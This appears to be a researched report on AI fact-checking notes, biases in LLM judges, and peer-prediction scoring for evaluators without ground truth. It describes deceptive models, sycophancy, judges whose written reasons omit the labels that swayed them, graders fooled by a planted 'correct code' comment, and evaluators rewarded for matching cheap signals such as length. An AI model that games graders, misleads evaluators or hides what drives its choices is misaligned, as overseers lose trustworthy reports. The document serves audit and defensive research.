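A writer with 25 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 70 undecided has a hit rate of 20%, which allows it to submit 500 notes a day. At 10%, the limit is 50. This gives developers a strong reason to improve their writers, but unlike a forecaster's record, the hit rate is based on agreement among raters rather than on what happened.

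### Whether people end up understanding more

The best-known experiment on AI and lasting beliefs is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or an unrelated subject with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model received each person's reasons and had three rounds of conversation, about eight minutes in total, to change their mind.

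In the original analysis, belief fell by about 21% in the first study, compared with 1% in the control group. The researchers contacted those participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation.

In June 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the published data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the journal noted inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows that a coding error had added to the dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and still show a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan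 Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding therefore looks sound despite the errors.

Facts seem to account for most of the AI's persuasive effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied the conversation in several ways, such as telling people about the AI's aim, halving its replies or replacing the dialogue with one tailored message. None of these changes made much difference. The effect fell substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments.

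Invented facts also persuade people. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against them. Participants also rated the AI that promoted the theories as more informative and its arguments as stronger, so their ratings favored the worse information. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started.

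A reduction in one false belief is also a narrow measure of understanding. Someone may drop a theory because the AI sounded authoritative, without becoming any better at judging the next one. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested whether the effect extended to new theories. People who had discussed theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 were later less receptive to theories about the second. But the study describes the evidence for this later effect as much weaker than the evidence for the original one.

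Two months is a long follow-up in this field, and studies that follow people for years are very rare. None of the experiments on notes or AI dialogues described here lasted a year, so they can't show whether someone who used these tools throughout their twenties would be better informed at forty.

### Letting a future AI settle the question

Some questions about reasoning, such as whether a government report summarized the evidence fairly, have no outcome to check an answer against. Some people working on forecasting propose having a more capable AI answer them later. Forecasters would predict today what an AI in 2046 will conclude, and receive a score once it has answered.

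The attraction is that people could start making useful forecasts now, before the judge exists. The difficulty is that a proper scoring rule would reward them for predicting the verdict, whether or not it is right:

P(verdict "fair") = P(fair) × a + P(unfair) × b

Here *a* is the chance that the judge approves a fair report, and *b* is the chance that it approves an unfair one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the report is fair. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, the best forecast is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%, close to the forecaster's real view. If *b* is instead 50% because the judge is likely to share a popular misconception, the best forecast is 62%, so the forecaster has to call the report probably fair despite believing that it probably isn't.

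People with a stake in the verdict could also try to change it, for example by filling the internet with favorable articles for the future model to learn from. A longer wait would give them more time to do this. Whoever builds or chooses the model would have even more influence.

The investment firm a16z crypto recommends a different arrangement for prediction markets, in which the organizers name an existing model in advance and publish exactly how it will settle the question. Nobody could retrain the model later, so a manipulator would have to corrupt the sources it reads or have tampered with its training long before. This is a sensible way to settle whether a reported event happened. It doesn't help with questions that are too hard for today's models, and those questions are the reason to wait for a better model.

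### Tidy citations and consensus

Critics worry that all these tools will favor text that looks well researched and agrees with accepted opinion. Some of the checks do encourage this. Before X lets a new AI writer publish notes, at least 95% of its recent notes must contain links that work. Working links are easy to verify but can lead to bad sources. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a peer-reviewed paper without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

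Checking claims against published evidence can also penalize people who are right early. In 2011, a claim checker would have found that the US government's final evaluation of Moving to Opportunity contradicted the claim that better neighborhoods raised children's later earnings. A few years later, tax records supported the claim. A checker can reduce this harm by distinguishing claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that nobody has tested yet, but that wouldn't have helped in 2011, because the available evidence did seem to contradict the claim.

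The designers of Community Notes have answers to both worries. On sources, Miller and colleagues' system tests links and, for posts with images or video, also compares screenshots of the post and the cited page, rejecting notes whose source doesn't match. On consensus, the designers stress that human raters, not the AI or the company, decide which notes appear. Wojcik and colleagues also chose to miss some good notes rather than show bad ones, because they thought bad notes would do more harm to the program and its users.

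Human control protects against notes that most people can see are wrong. It protects less against shared mistakes, and raters can only approve notes that someone has written. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human-written note. Miller and colleagues interpret this as people seeing the AI's note and feeling no need to write another. It could also mean that volunteers are leaving the work to a faster AI, in which case the AI's notes increasingly determine which corrections people can vote on.

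## Testing AI judges for bias toward long, confident and polished answers

A tidy layout or a confident tone can sway the LLM judges that grade advice, articles and AI-written notes, just as it can sway readers. Length, formatting and tone are *surface features*, which can change while the content stays the same. Anyone with access to a judge can test it for this bias by changing one surface feature and checking whether the verdict changes.

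### An audit with matched pairs

Suppose a public employment service plans to use an LLM judge to choose between career-advice chatbots, but worries that the judge likes headings and bullet points. It could run an audit in five steps:

1. Write 100 pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose.
2. Show the judge each pair in both orders, and let it call a tie.
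3. Write 100 more pairs in which one answer contains a mistake. Show them in plain prose, then again with headings and bullet points added to the wrong answer only.
4. Resend the plain versions from step 3 unchanged, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
5. Have several people judge the same pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

Say that among the equally good pairs, the judge picks the formatted answer in both orders 70 times, the plain answer in both orders 10 times, and whichever answer comes first 20 times. Swapping the order therefore changes the winner in 20% of pairs, and the formatted answers get 160 of the 200 verdicts. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, summarizes results like these in a *bias score*:

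bias score = share of verdicts for the feature − share against it

The judge's score here is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A judge that always calls a tie scores 0, and one that always picks the formatted answer scores 1. If people choose the formatted answer 57% of the time, they score 0.14, so their preference for formatting is much weaker than the judge's.

The pairs with a mistake show whether the judge will pass over a better answer. Suppose it picks the correct answer 94 times in plain prose and 88 times once the wrong answers have headings, with seven verdicts changing for the worse and one for the better. Resending the plain versions changes two verdicts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these chance changes and call the rest the *excess*:

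excess = share changed by the feature − share changed by resending = 8% − 2% = 6%

This judge usually picks the formatted answer when two answers are equally good, but seldom picks a formatted answer with a mistake over a correct one without formatting. The preference could still determine which chatbot the service buys. Two chatbots might be equally good on 60% of questions and each better on 20%, with only one of them using headings. The one with headings would win about 80% of the ties, nearly all the questions on which it is better and 12% of those on which it is worse. In total, it would win about 70% of the comparisons, although the two are equally good overall.

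The comparison with people needs a correction for lucky agreement. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the raters agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by guessing, κ is 0.6. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on human-rated chatbot conversations. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 85% of the human verdicts, but its κ was 0.51. The gap is due partly to chance agreement and partly to ties. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, but κ includes them, so a judge that picks a winner in those pairs loses agreement.

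### What early studies found

Researchers knew about these problems almost as soon as they began using LLM judges. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but also that judges could favor an answer because of its position or length, or because they had written it themselves. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which swapping the order of two answers changed 25 to 50% of verdicts.

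In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues published a correction for length that uses regression. In simplified form, it fits the judge's verdicts to

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + b × d))

where d is how much longer answer A is, b is the estimated effect of length, and q is A's advantage apart from length. Setting d to zero then predicts the verdict for answers of equal length. If q is 0 and b × d is 0.6, A wins 65% of the time before the correction and 50% after it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) notes that the corrected scores were harder to manipulate with long answers and closer to the rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. However, if an answer is longer because it is more complete, the correction can also remove credit it deserves.

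### Formatting, length and confidence

Soumik measured formatting bias with 50 pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. Each pair appeared in both orders. To measure length bias, the study compared 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, with versions padded to an average of 178 words without new facts.

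| Judge | Bias score for markdown | Bias score for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since it was strongest for technical and factual questions, where lists help, and weakest for creative writing. To check this against human preferences, two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two raters are too few to give a precise human baseline, and these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But even the upper end of the margin of error for the human result, 70%, is well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

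The five judges differed in how they treated padding, but all of them usually preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful. They preferred complete answers to versions cut to about 40% of their length in 88 to 100% of cases.

Confidence has a more extreme effect, at least on one judge. For *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote answers to 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Some stated the answer flatly, and others added a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". When both answers were correct, GPT-4o-mini chose the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and called the other four ties.

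It showed no such preference when it graded answers one at a time, accepting 99.8% of the correct confident answers and 99.9% of the correct hedged ones. In pairs, it favored the confident answer when both were correct, but it chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one in only 2 of 1,280 pairs.

However, the judge had the correct answer throughout, and nobody compared its choices with people's. For a settled fact, an unhedged statement may also be the better answer. In a forecast about preschools, though, "will" is a stronger claim than "will probably", and a judge that always preferred "will" would reward overconfidence.

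Flawed test items can make an AI judge look more biased than it is. In Datta and Baitalik's 80-item pilot, the judge accepted 95% of correct confident answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. The gap mostly disappeared after the researchers rewrote unnatural sentences, especially in Hindi, and added quality checks.

Surface features can mislead a judge more when it has to work out the answer itself. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, had judges decide whether programs were correct without showing them a solution or tests. Adding the comment "correct code" raised the share of correct Python programs that GPT-4o accepted from 85 to 92%, but cut the share of faulty ones it caught from 63 to 51%. A comment that misdescribed the task lowered the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 87 to 60%, although the code ran as before.

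### Does a judge favor its own answers?

A model that ranks its own answers highly may be right to do so. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore separates deserved wins from undeserved ones. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of pairs, and it picks itself in 95% of those and in 30% of the rest. Its net bias is

0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09

so it picks itself 9 percentage points too often. The 30% is the more worrying figure, and the net bias partly hides it because the judge sometimes also rejects its own better answers.

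*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found large raw differences in how ten recent judges scored their own answers compared with other models' answers. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, while one Qwen model scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would do little. A model probably writes and grades by the same standard, which would produce this result even if it never recognized its own work. The outside judges' rankings aren't ground truth, so the study doesn't show whose ranking was right. The judges favored answers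 from related models about as much as their own, so the employment service should choose a judge from a company that made none of the chatbots it is comparing.

### Labels that judges seldom mention

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluators can catch an AI judge's bias by reading its written reasons. They gave six judges 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and attached invented labels to the answers, such as a date of 2025 or 1950. Then they swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judges picked an answer when it had the favored label.

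GPT-4o picked an explanation 30 percentage points more often when its label said 2025, and Claude 3 Haiku picked a story 71 points more often. Judges also favored text whose label called the author educated or an expert, while gender and ethnicity had no consistent effect. Yet the date never appeared in the reasons that four of the six judges gave for choosing an explanation. It appeared about half the time for the other two, which were still influenced by it.

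A date can be relevant to a factual answer, since a 1950 explanation may be obsolete, but it is a poor reason to prefer a story. Yet the shifts were larger for stories (an average of 23 points across all labels and judges, against 18 for explanations), and the judges mentioned the labels less often there. They had to give only a brief reason, which might explain some of the omissions. An auditor who read the reasons without swapping the labels would have missed most of the bias.

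### Where the biases come from

Training on human preferences is one likely cause of bias toward long answers. If raters tend to like longer answers, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and researchers had found reward models doing this by 2023. But training doesn't always have this effect. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four of five reward models were better at recognizing a correct solution to a mathematics problem when it was concise. One of them chose the correct solution over an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was verbose.

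Lukassen and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of further training by comparing Qwen3.8-27B with two models built on it that return probabilities instead of written verdicts. Telling the original model that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for the two models built on it. The cause could be the extra training, the lack of a written explanation or the different form of the request. A clean test would require training two otherwise identical judges on different raters' preferences, which none of these studies did.

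There is better evidence that surface features matter most when neither answer's content is clearly better. The same study tested eight models that return probabilities. In most of its tests, a surface change reversed 30% of the verdicts the models had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. The exceptions were adding an emotional tone or an invented citation to the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts.

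### Are newer judges less biased?

Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts beyond chance, but at most 6% of any newer judge's. Padding an answer improved its chances with GPT-3.5 Turbo but hurt them with all five newer judges, enough that some better answers lost. Emotional tone and invented citations influenced the newer judges at least as much as the older ones.

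Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy fell from 97% to 84%, averaged over the tests with padding and emotional tone. The drop is less serious than it sounds, because both answers in these pairs were factually correct and the "better" one was only clearer. An angry or padded rewrite may really be less clear. Judges may also have been right to distrust the citations, since some were implausible.

Order still matters when two answers are very close. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four AI judges released in 2024 and 2025 compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed 24 to 53% of verdicts, and the judges usually favored the summary next to the article in the prompt. Soumik found almost no position bias, but that test was easy to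 pass because the two answers were identical and ties were allowed.

A buyer also can't assume that a consistent judge is fair. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when given the same pair of answers again, but it was also the most biased of the 21 judges by the order of the answers.

### What corrections achieve

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. The table shows how often two of the judges matched the reference verdicts under five of those methods. The ordinary pairs are chatbot answers rated by people, and each trick pair includes a worse answer that is superficially appealing.

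| Method | Cost | Claude, ordinary | Claude, trick | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 call | 58.0% | 74.0% | 65.0% | 73.4% |
| Both orders, tie if they disagree | 2 calls | 58.8% | 70.0% | 66.5% | 62.3% |
| Score five criteria | 1 call | 60.0% | 74.0% | 64.0% | 71.9% |
| Reason step by step first | 1 call | 65.2% | 87.0% | 65.4% | 76.4% |
| All three | 2 calls | 69.5% | 78.0% | 65.7% | 65.3% |

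Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict is the safest choice here. It reduced Claude's bias score for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and needs no extra calls, though the judge writes more text. Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it turned many correct verdicts on the trick pairs into ties. The combined method cost about $0.015 per comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71% on ordinary pairs, the highest figure in the study.

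Better agreement with people did not always mean less bias. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people on ordinary pairs by 11.5 points, but Claude's bias score for markdown rose slightly, to 0.73, and its score for padding went from −0.12 to 0.14. An audit therefore has to measure surface bias directly, even if a judge's agreement with people improves.

Scoring criteria separately may not isolate style from substance either. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four older AI judges score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Scores on most of the criteria rose and fell almost together, with correlations often above 0.93. The five scores left 26 to 90% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained, depending on the judge.

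It is more direct to remove the difference before the judge sees it. Zarei and colleagues had the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article. The longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%, but this took repeated rewriting. Allowing ties and having the judge reflect on each criterion also cut disagreements between its verdicts in the two orders by 44 to 65%, though a judge that calls more ties picks fewer winners. Soumik similarly recommends giving all answers the same formatting, which a short program could do at almost no cost.

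Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that a checker from the same model family was not enough, and that the best checker from outside the family depended on the bias. Even unrelated judges may make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that largely the same prompts misled both their newer LLM judges and the models that return probabilities.

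### Judging without an answer key

Most of these tests use short questions with a correct answer or an agreed better one, so they provide little direct evidence of how a judge would grade a twenty-year policy or a career decision. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that tone and style may matter more when there is no reference answer. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of fiction, gives this some support. In 59 of 60 pairs, an LLM judge preferred the story by a model that reasons before writing, while human readers were divided. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but it preferred the reasoning model's stories just as strongly when sentence length barely differed, so the researchers could not fully explain its preference.

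Some tests for bias don't require knowing the right answer. For example, changing the layout of a policy assessment shouldn't change its grade, whether or not its forecast comes true. Testing whether a judge prefers the worse of two assessments is harder, because someone has to know which one is better. When no one knows, scoring judges requires other methods.

Past policies can supply a few such pairs. An auditor could write two assessments of Moving to Opportunity using only the evidence available in 2011, one confidently ruling out any earnings gain for young children and the other leaving the question open. If the judge picked the confident assessment, that would be a clear warning of bias toward confidence. Picking the cautious one would prove little, because the judge might have learned the later results in training.

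## Scoring evaluators when the true answer is unavailable

Suppose a ministry asks several judges, human or AI, whether each of a hundred policy assessments is good or bad. It can't check their answers, because the policies' results won't be known for decades. A flat fee would pay a judge who skims as much as one who reads carefully. *Peer prediction* scores each answer by how it relates to other answers to the same question, without using the true answer. Developers can use the score as a training reward for an AI judge.

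If the truth will be known soon, an ordinary proper scoring rule is better. As Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a forecaster scored against the outcome has a reason to be honest whatever other people say. Peer prediction is for harder cases, such as estimating a policy's effect relative to an alternative that nobody tried.

### Why paying for agreement fails

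The simplest method is to pay judges when their answers match. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game on this principle. Two players saw the same image and scored if they described it with the same word, which produced many cheap image labels. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx. The other player probably doesn't know the species, so the first does better to type "lynx". Paying for agreement therefore discourages people from reporting anything that few others know.

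Rewarding judges for agreeing with each other can discourage honest criticism. Suppose 90% of a ministry's assessments are good, and each judge reads an assessment correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. When one judge finds an assessment bad, there is still a 62% chance that a second judge will call it good, because most assessments are good. The first judge is therefore more likely to match the second by saying "good" than by answering honestly.

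### Peer prediction with known odds

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way around this. The organizer turns each judge's report into a forecast of what another judge will say, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, where lower is better, this gives

score = (P(other judge says "good" | your report) − x)²

where x is 1 if the other judge says "good" and 0 otherwise. In the ministry's case, a report of "bad" becomes a forecast of 62%, and a report of "good" becomes 78%. A judge who finds an assessment bad really does believe the 62%, so honesty gives the better expected score, 0.24 against 0.27. Honest reporting is an *equilibrium*, which means that no judge can gain by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs.

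To calculate these forecasts, the organizer has to know how often assessments are good and how accurate the judges are, and the judges must share those beliefs. What a judge sees must also carry some information about the report the judge is compared with. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents for economic theory, describes a proposed grading scheme that broke this last condition. The scheme scored graders against a quantity constructed to be independent of what they had seen, so the graders had no reason to report what they saw. An internal reviewer rejected it.

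Even when all the conditions hold, judges can score better by all giving the same answer than by answering honestly. If every judge always says "good", each scores (0.78 − 1)², or about 0.05. Honest judges average 0.19, which is much worse, and they also have to read the assessments.

### Surprisingly common answers

The organizer doesn't need to know the odds under the *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the score, which is the sum of two parts:

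Information score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

Prediction score = Σ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here *k* is the respondent's own answer, x̄ is the share of the group that gave an answer, y is the respondent's prediction of that share, and ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The sum in the second line runs over every possible answer *j*. The information score is positive when an answer is *surprisingly common*, meaning more common than the group predicted. The prediction score has a maximum of zero, reached when the respondent predicts every share exactly.

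A puzzle in the slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) shows why predictions of other people's answers are informative. If a circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3, how many times does it rotate before it returns to its starting point? The answer is 4, although 3 seems obvious, and the people who set this problem for the American SAT in 1982 got it wrong. Anyone who knows why it is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but people who say 3 seldom expect anyone to say 4.

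Suppose 30% of a group answers 4, and the group's average prediction for that answer is 10%. Everyone who answered 4 gets an information score of log(0.30/0.10), or 1.10. If the other 70% answer 3 and the average prediction for that answer is 90%, each of them gets log(0.70/0.90), or −0.25. The minority scores higher, and the organizer can calculate both scores without knowing the correct answer.

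Honest answers can also earn higher scores on matters of opinion. People who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't, because their own opinion is some evidence of what others think. Each of them should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common the view is.

Prelec's result requires a very large group whose members start with the same beliefs. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that they will, everyone scores zero. But if everyone reports the opposite of what they believe, and predicts accordingly, they score as high as they would by being honest. The method also rewards sincere answers whether or not they are right. The correct answer scored highest in the puzzle because people who knew it foresaw the common mistake, which won't always happen.

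Mytsyk and colleagues used this score to train a small language model, SmolLM3-3B, not to give in when a user disagrees. For each true-or-false question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". Training reinforced the responses with the highest scores and never used the correct answers. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

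The method performed about as well as two others that trained on correct answers, but it needed considerably more computing. When the researchers removed the prediction score, training no longer made the model less likely to give in. This kind of training can bring a model's answers closer to what it already believes, but it can't correct a false belief reflected in all 64 responses.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

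If judges rate many items, the organizer can detect blind agreement without asking for predictions. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a *multi-task rule*, which in its simplest form is

payoff = [same answer on the same item] − [same answer on two different items]

Each bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The second bracket compares one judge's answer on one item with the other judge's answer on a different item. If both judges call everything good, their answers match in both brackets, so they score zero.

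Now suppose that half the assessments are good and each judge still reads them correctly with probability 0.8, independently. Two honest judges of the same assessment agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. When they judge different assessments, they agree 50% of the time, so the expected payoff is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

| What both judges do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Payoff |
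|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they find | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Say "good" if the assessment is long | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that the questions have yes-or-no answers, the items are similar, and judges don't know whom they are paired with. They also assume that judges do better than chance when they try, and that their errors are independent given the true answer. Under these assumptions, no other equilibrium gives judges a higher reward than careful, honest reporting. They would get the same reward if they all reported the opposite of what they found, but that would take just as much work.

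The last row of the table breaks another of the assumptions behind this result, so it doesn't contradict it. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a judge who makes no effort can only guess, but real judges can see at a glance whether an assessment is long. Suppose half the assessments are long, and both judges base their reports on length and judge it without error. They then agree on every item and on only half of the mismatched pairs, for a payoff of 0.5. That is nearly three times the payoff from honest reading, even if length has nothing to do with quality.

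### Coordinating on cheap signals

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied scoring methods that rely only on the judges' reports and work without prior knowledge of how the judges' observations are distributed. They proved that for any such method, there are situations in which all the judges would be better off reporting something they can observe with little effort than reporting honestly. In their main example, where students grade each other's essays, these easy observations include length, formatting and grammatical errors.

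In the proof, the organizer sees only the reports, and judges can produce exactly the same pattern of reports from a signal that takes little effort to get as from careful reading. Both methods then earn the same payment, but careful reading takes more effort, so every judge prefers the easier signal. Raising the payments doesn't help, because it raises them for both methods.

Judges who start out honest won't necessarily stay honest. If one judge switches to reporting length while the other stays honest, the switcher's payoff falls from 0.18 to 0. But if the other judge goes by length on a share *q* of items, the payoff is 0.5q for reporting length and 0.18(1 − q) for honest reading, so reporting length has the higher payoff once *q* exceeds about 26%. LLM judges may share a bias toward length or style before training starts, and if the bias is strong enough, the multi-task rule will reinforce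 it.

### Checking a few answers

Gao and colleagues recommend checking some reports against the truth, or against a trusted evaluator such as a teaching assistant. Judges earn a reward for agreeing with the trusted report when there is one, and a flat fee otherwise. They don't know in advance which items the organizer will check. Similarly, Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still encourages honest forecasts if it only has some chance of being applied, so an organizer could ask forecasters about ten scientific studies and replicate one.

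Adding peer prediction for the unchecked items can greatly increase the number of checks needed. Suppose careful reading takes effort that a judge values at 0.03 points. On checked items, the ministry applies the multi-task rule with the truth in place of the second judge, so careful reading earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and reporting length earns nothing. If the ministry pays a flat fee for unchecked items, careful reading is worthwhile when the chance of a check is at least 0.03/0.3, or 10%.

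If the ministry instead applies the multi-task rule between judges to the unchecked items, judges who all report length earn 0.5 on each one. Honest judges earn more than they do only once the ministry checks about 56% of reports. Doubling every payment would lower the 10% to 5%, but the 56% only to 54%.

Gao and colleagues proved that flat pay never needs more checks than the combined approach, for any of the applicable peer-prediction methods that they knew of. Two of them had also used the flat-pay system in a large class for three years and found that it worked. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale required, but they showed that, in their own model, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium if a trusted judge has even a tiny chance of rating each item. That model leaves out signals that take little effort to observe, such as length and formatting,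 so Gao and colleagues' conclusion is the safer guide for judges who can see them.

### What happens when people try it

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these methods and concluded that organizations shouldn't use them yet, because the evidence that they make people more truthful is sparse and weak. One reason is that most of the methods are very hard to explain, and an incentive that people don't understand can't influence them. Experiments have also had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

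Some of the most encouraging evidence is for reciprocal scoring, a simpler method that rewards a group for predicting another group's median forecast. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues tested it with 1,284 people on ten forecasting tasks. Participants told they would earn the most by predicting superforecasters' answers were more accurate than those with no incentive for accuracy. In a second study, the researchers used the method to estimate how different policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, a causal question that no one can settle directly.

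Lehmann notes that the first study wasn't quite a test of two groups predicting each other, because the superforecasters' rewards depended on the real outcomes and participants may have assumed the superforecasters' forecasts were close to the truth. The study therefore supports using a trusted group as a stand-in for the truth more than it supports letting equally uninformed groups score each other.

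The complexity of a scoring rule matters less for language models, since training can reinforce high-scoring behavior even if the model doesn't understand the rule. But training can also reinforce any shortcut that scores well.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Qiu and colleagues adapted peer prediction to long written answers, which rarely match word for word. Several language models answer the same question. Another model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer (the target) is, with and without seeing another model's answer (the source). The source's score is

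score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

summed over all targets and experts. If seeing the source's answer makes the target's answer four times as likely, the source earns log 4, or about 1.39. The intuition is the same as in the circle puzzle. Someone who understands a problem can often anticipate other people's mistakes, so an informative answer should help an observer predict the others.

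Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score tracks quality by giving 37,079 questions from 85 subjects to three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The largest had 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the expert had only 7 billion. Larger versions generally scored higher, as they should if they give better answers.

They also used the score for training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert that produced the scores had 135 million parameters and no special training. Rewards from an LLM judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

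In another test, LLM judges did worse than random guessing at recognizing deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone has to rely on testimony, so an honest witness helps a great deal and a deceptive one does a lot of damage. The same trend appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, rather than through instructions to deceive.

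Peer prediction's advantage disappears when a capable judge is available. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether individual answers were correct, for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
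| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

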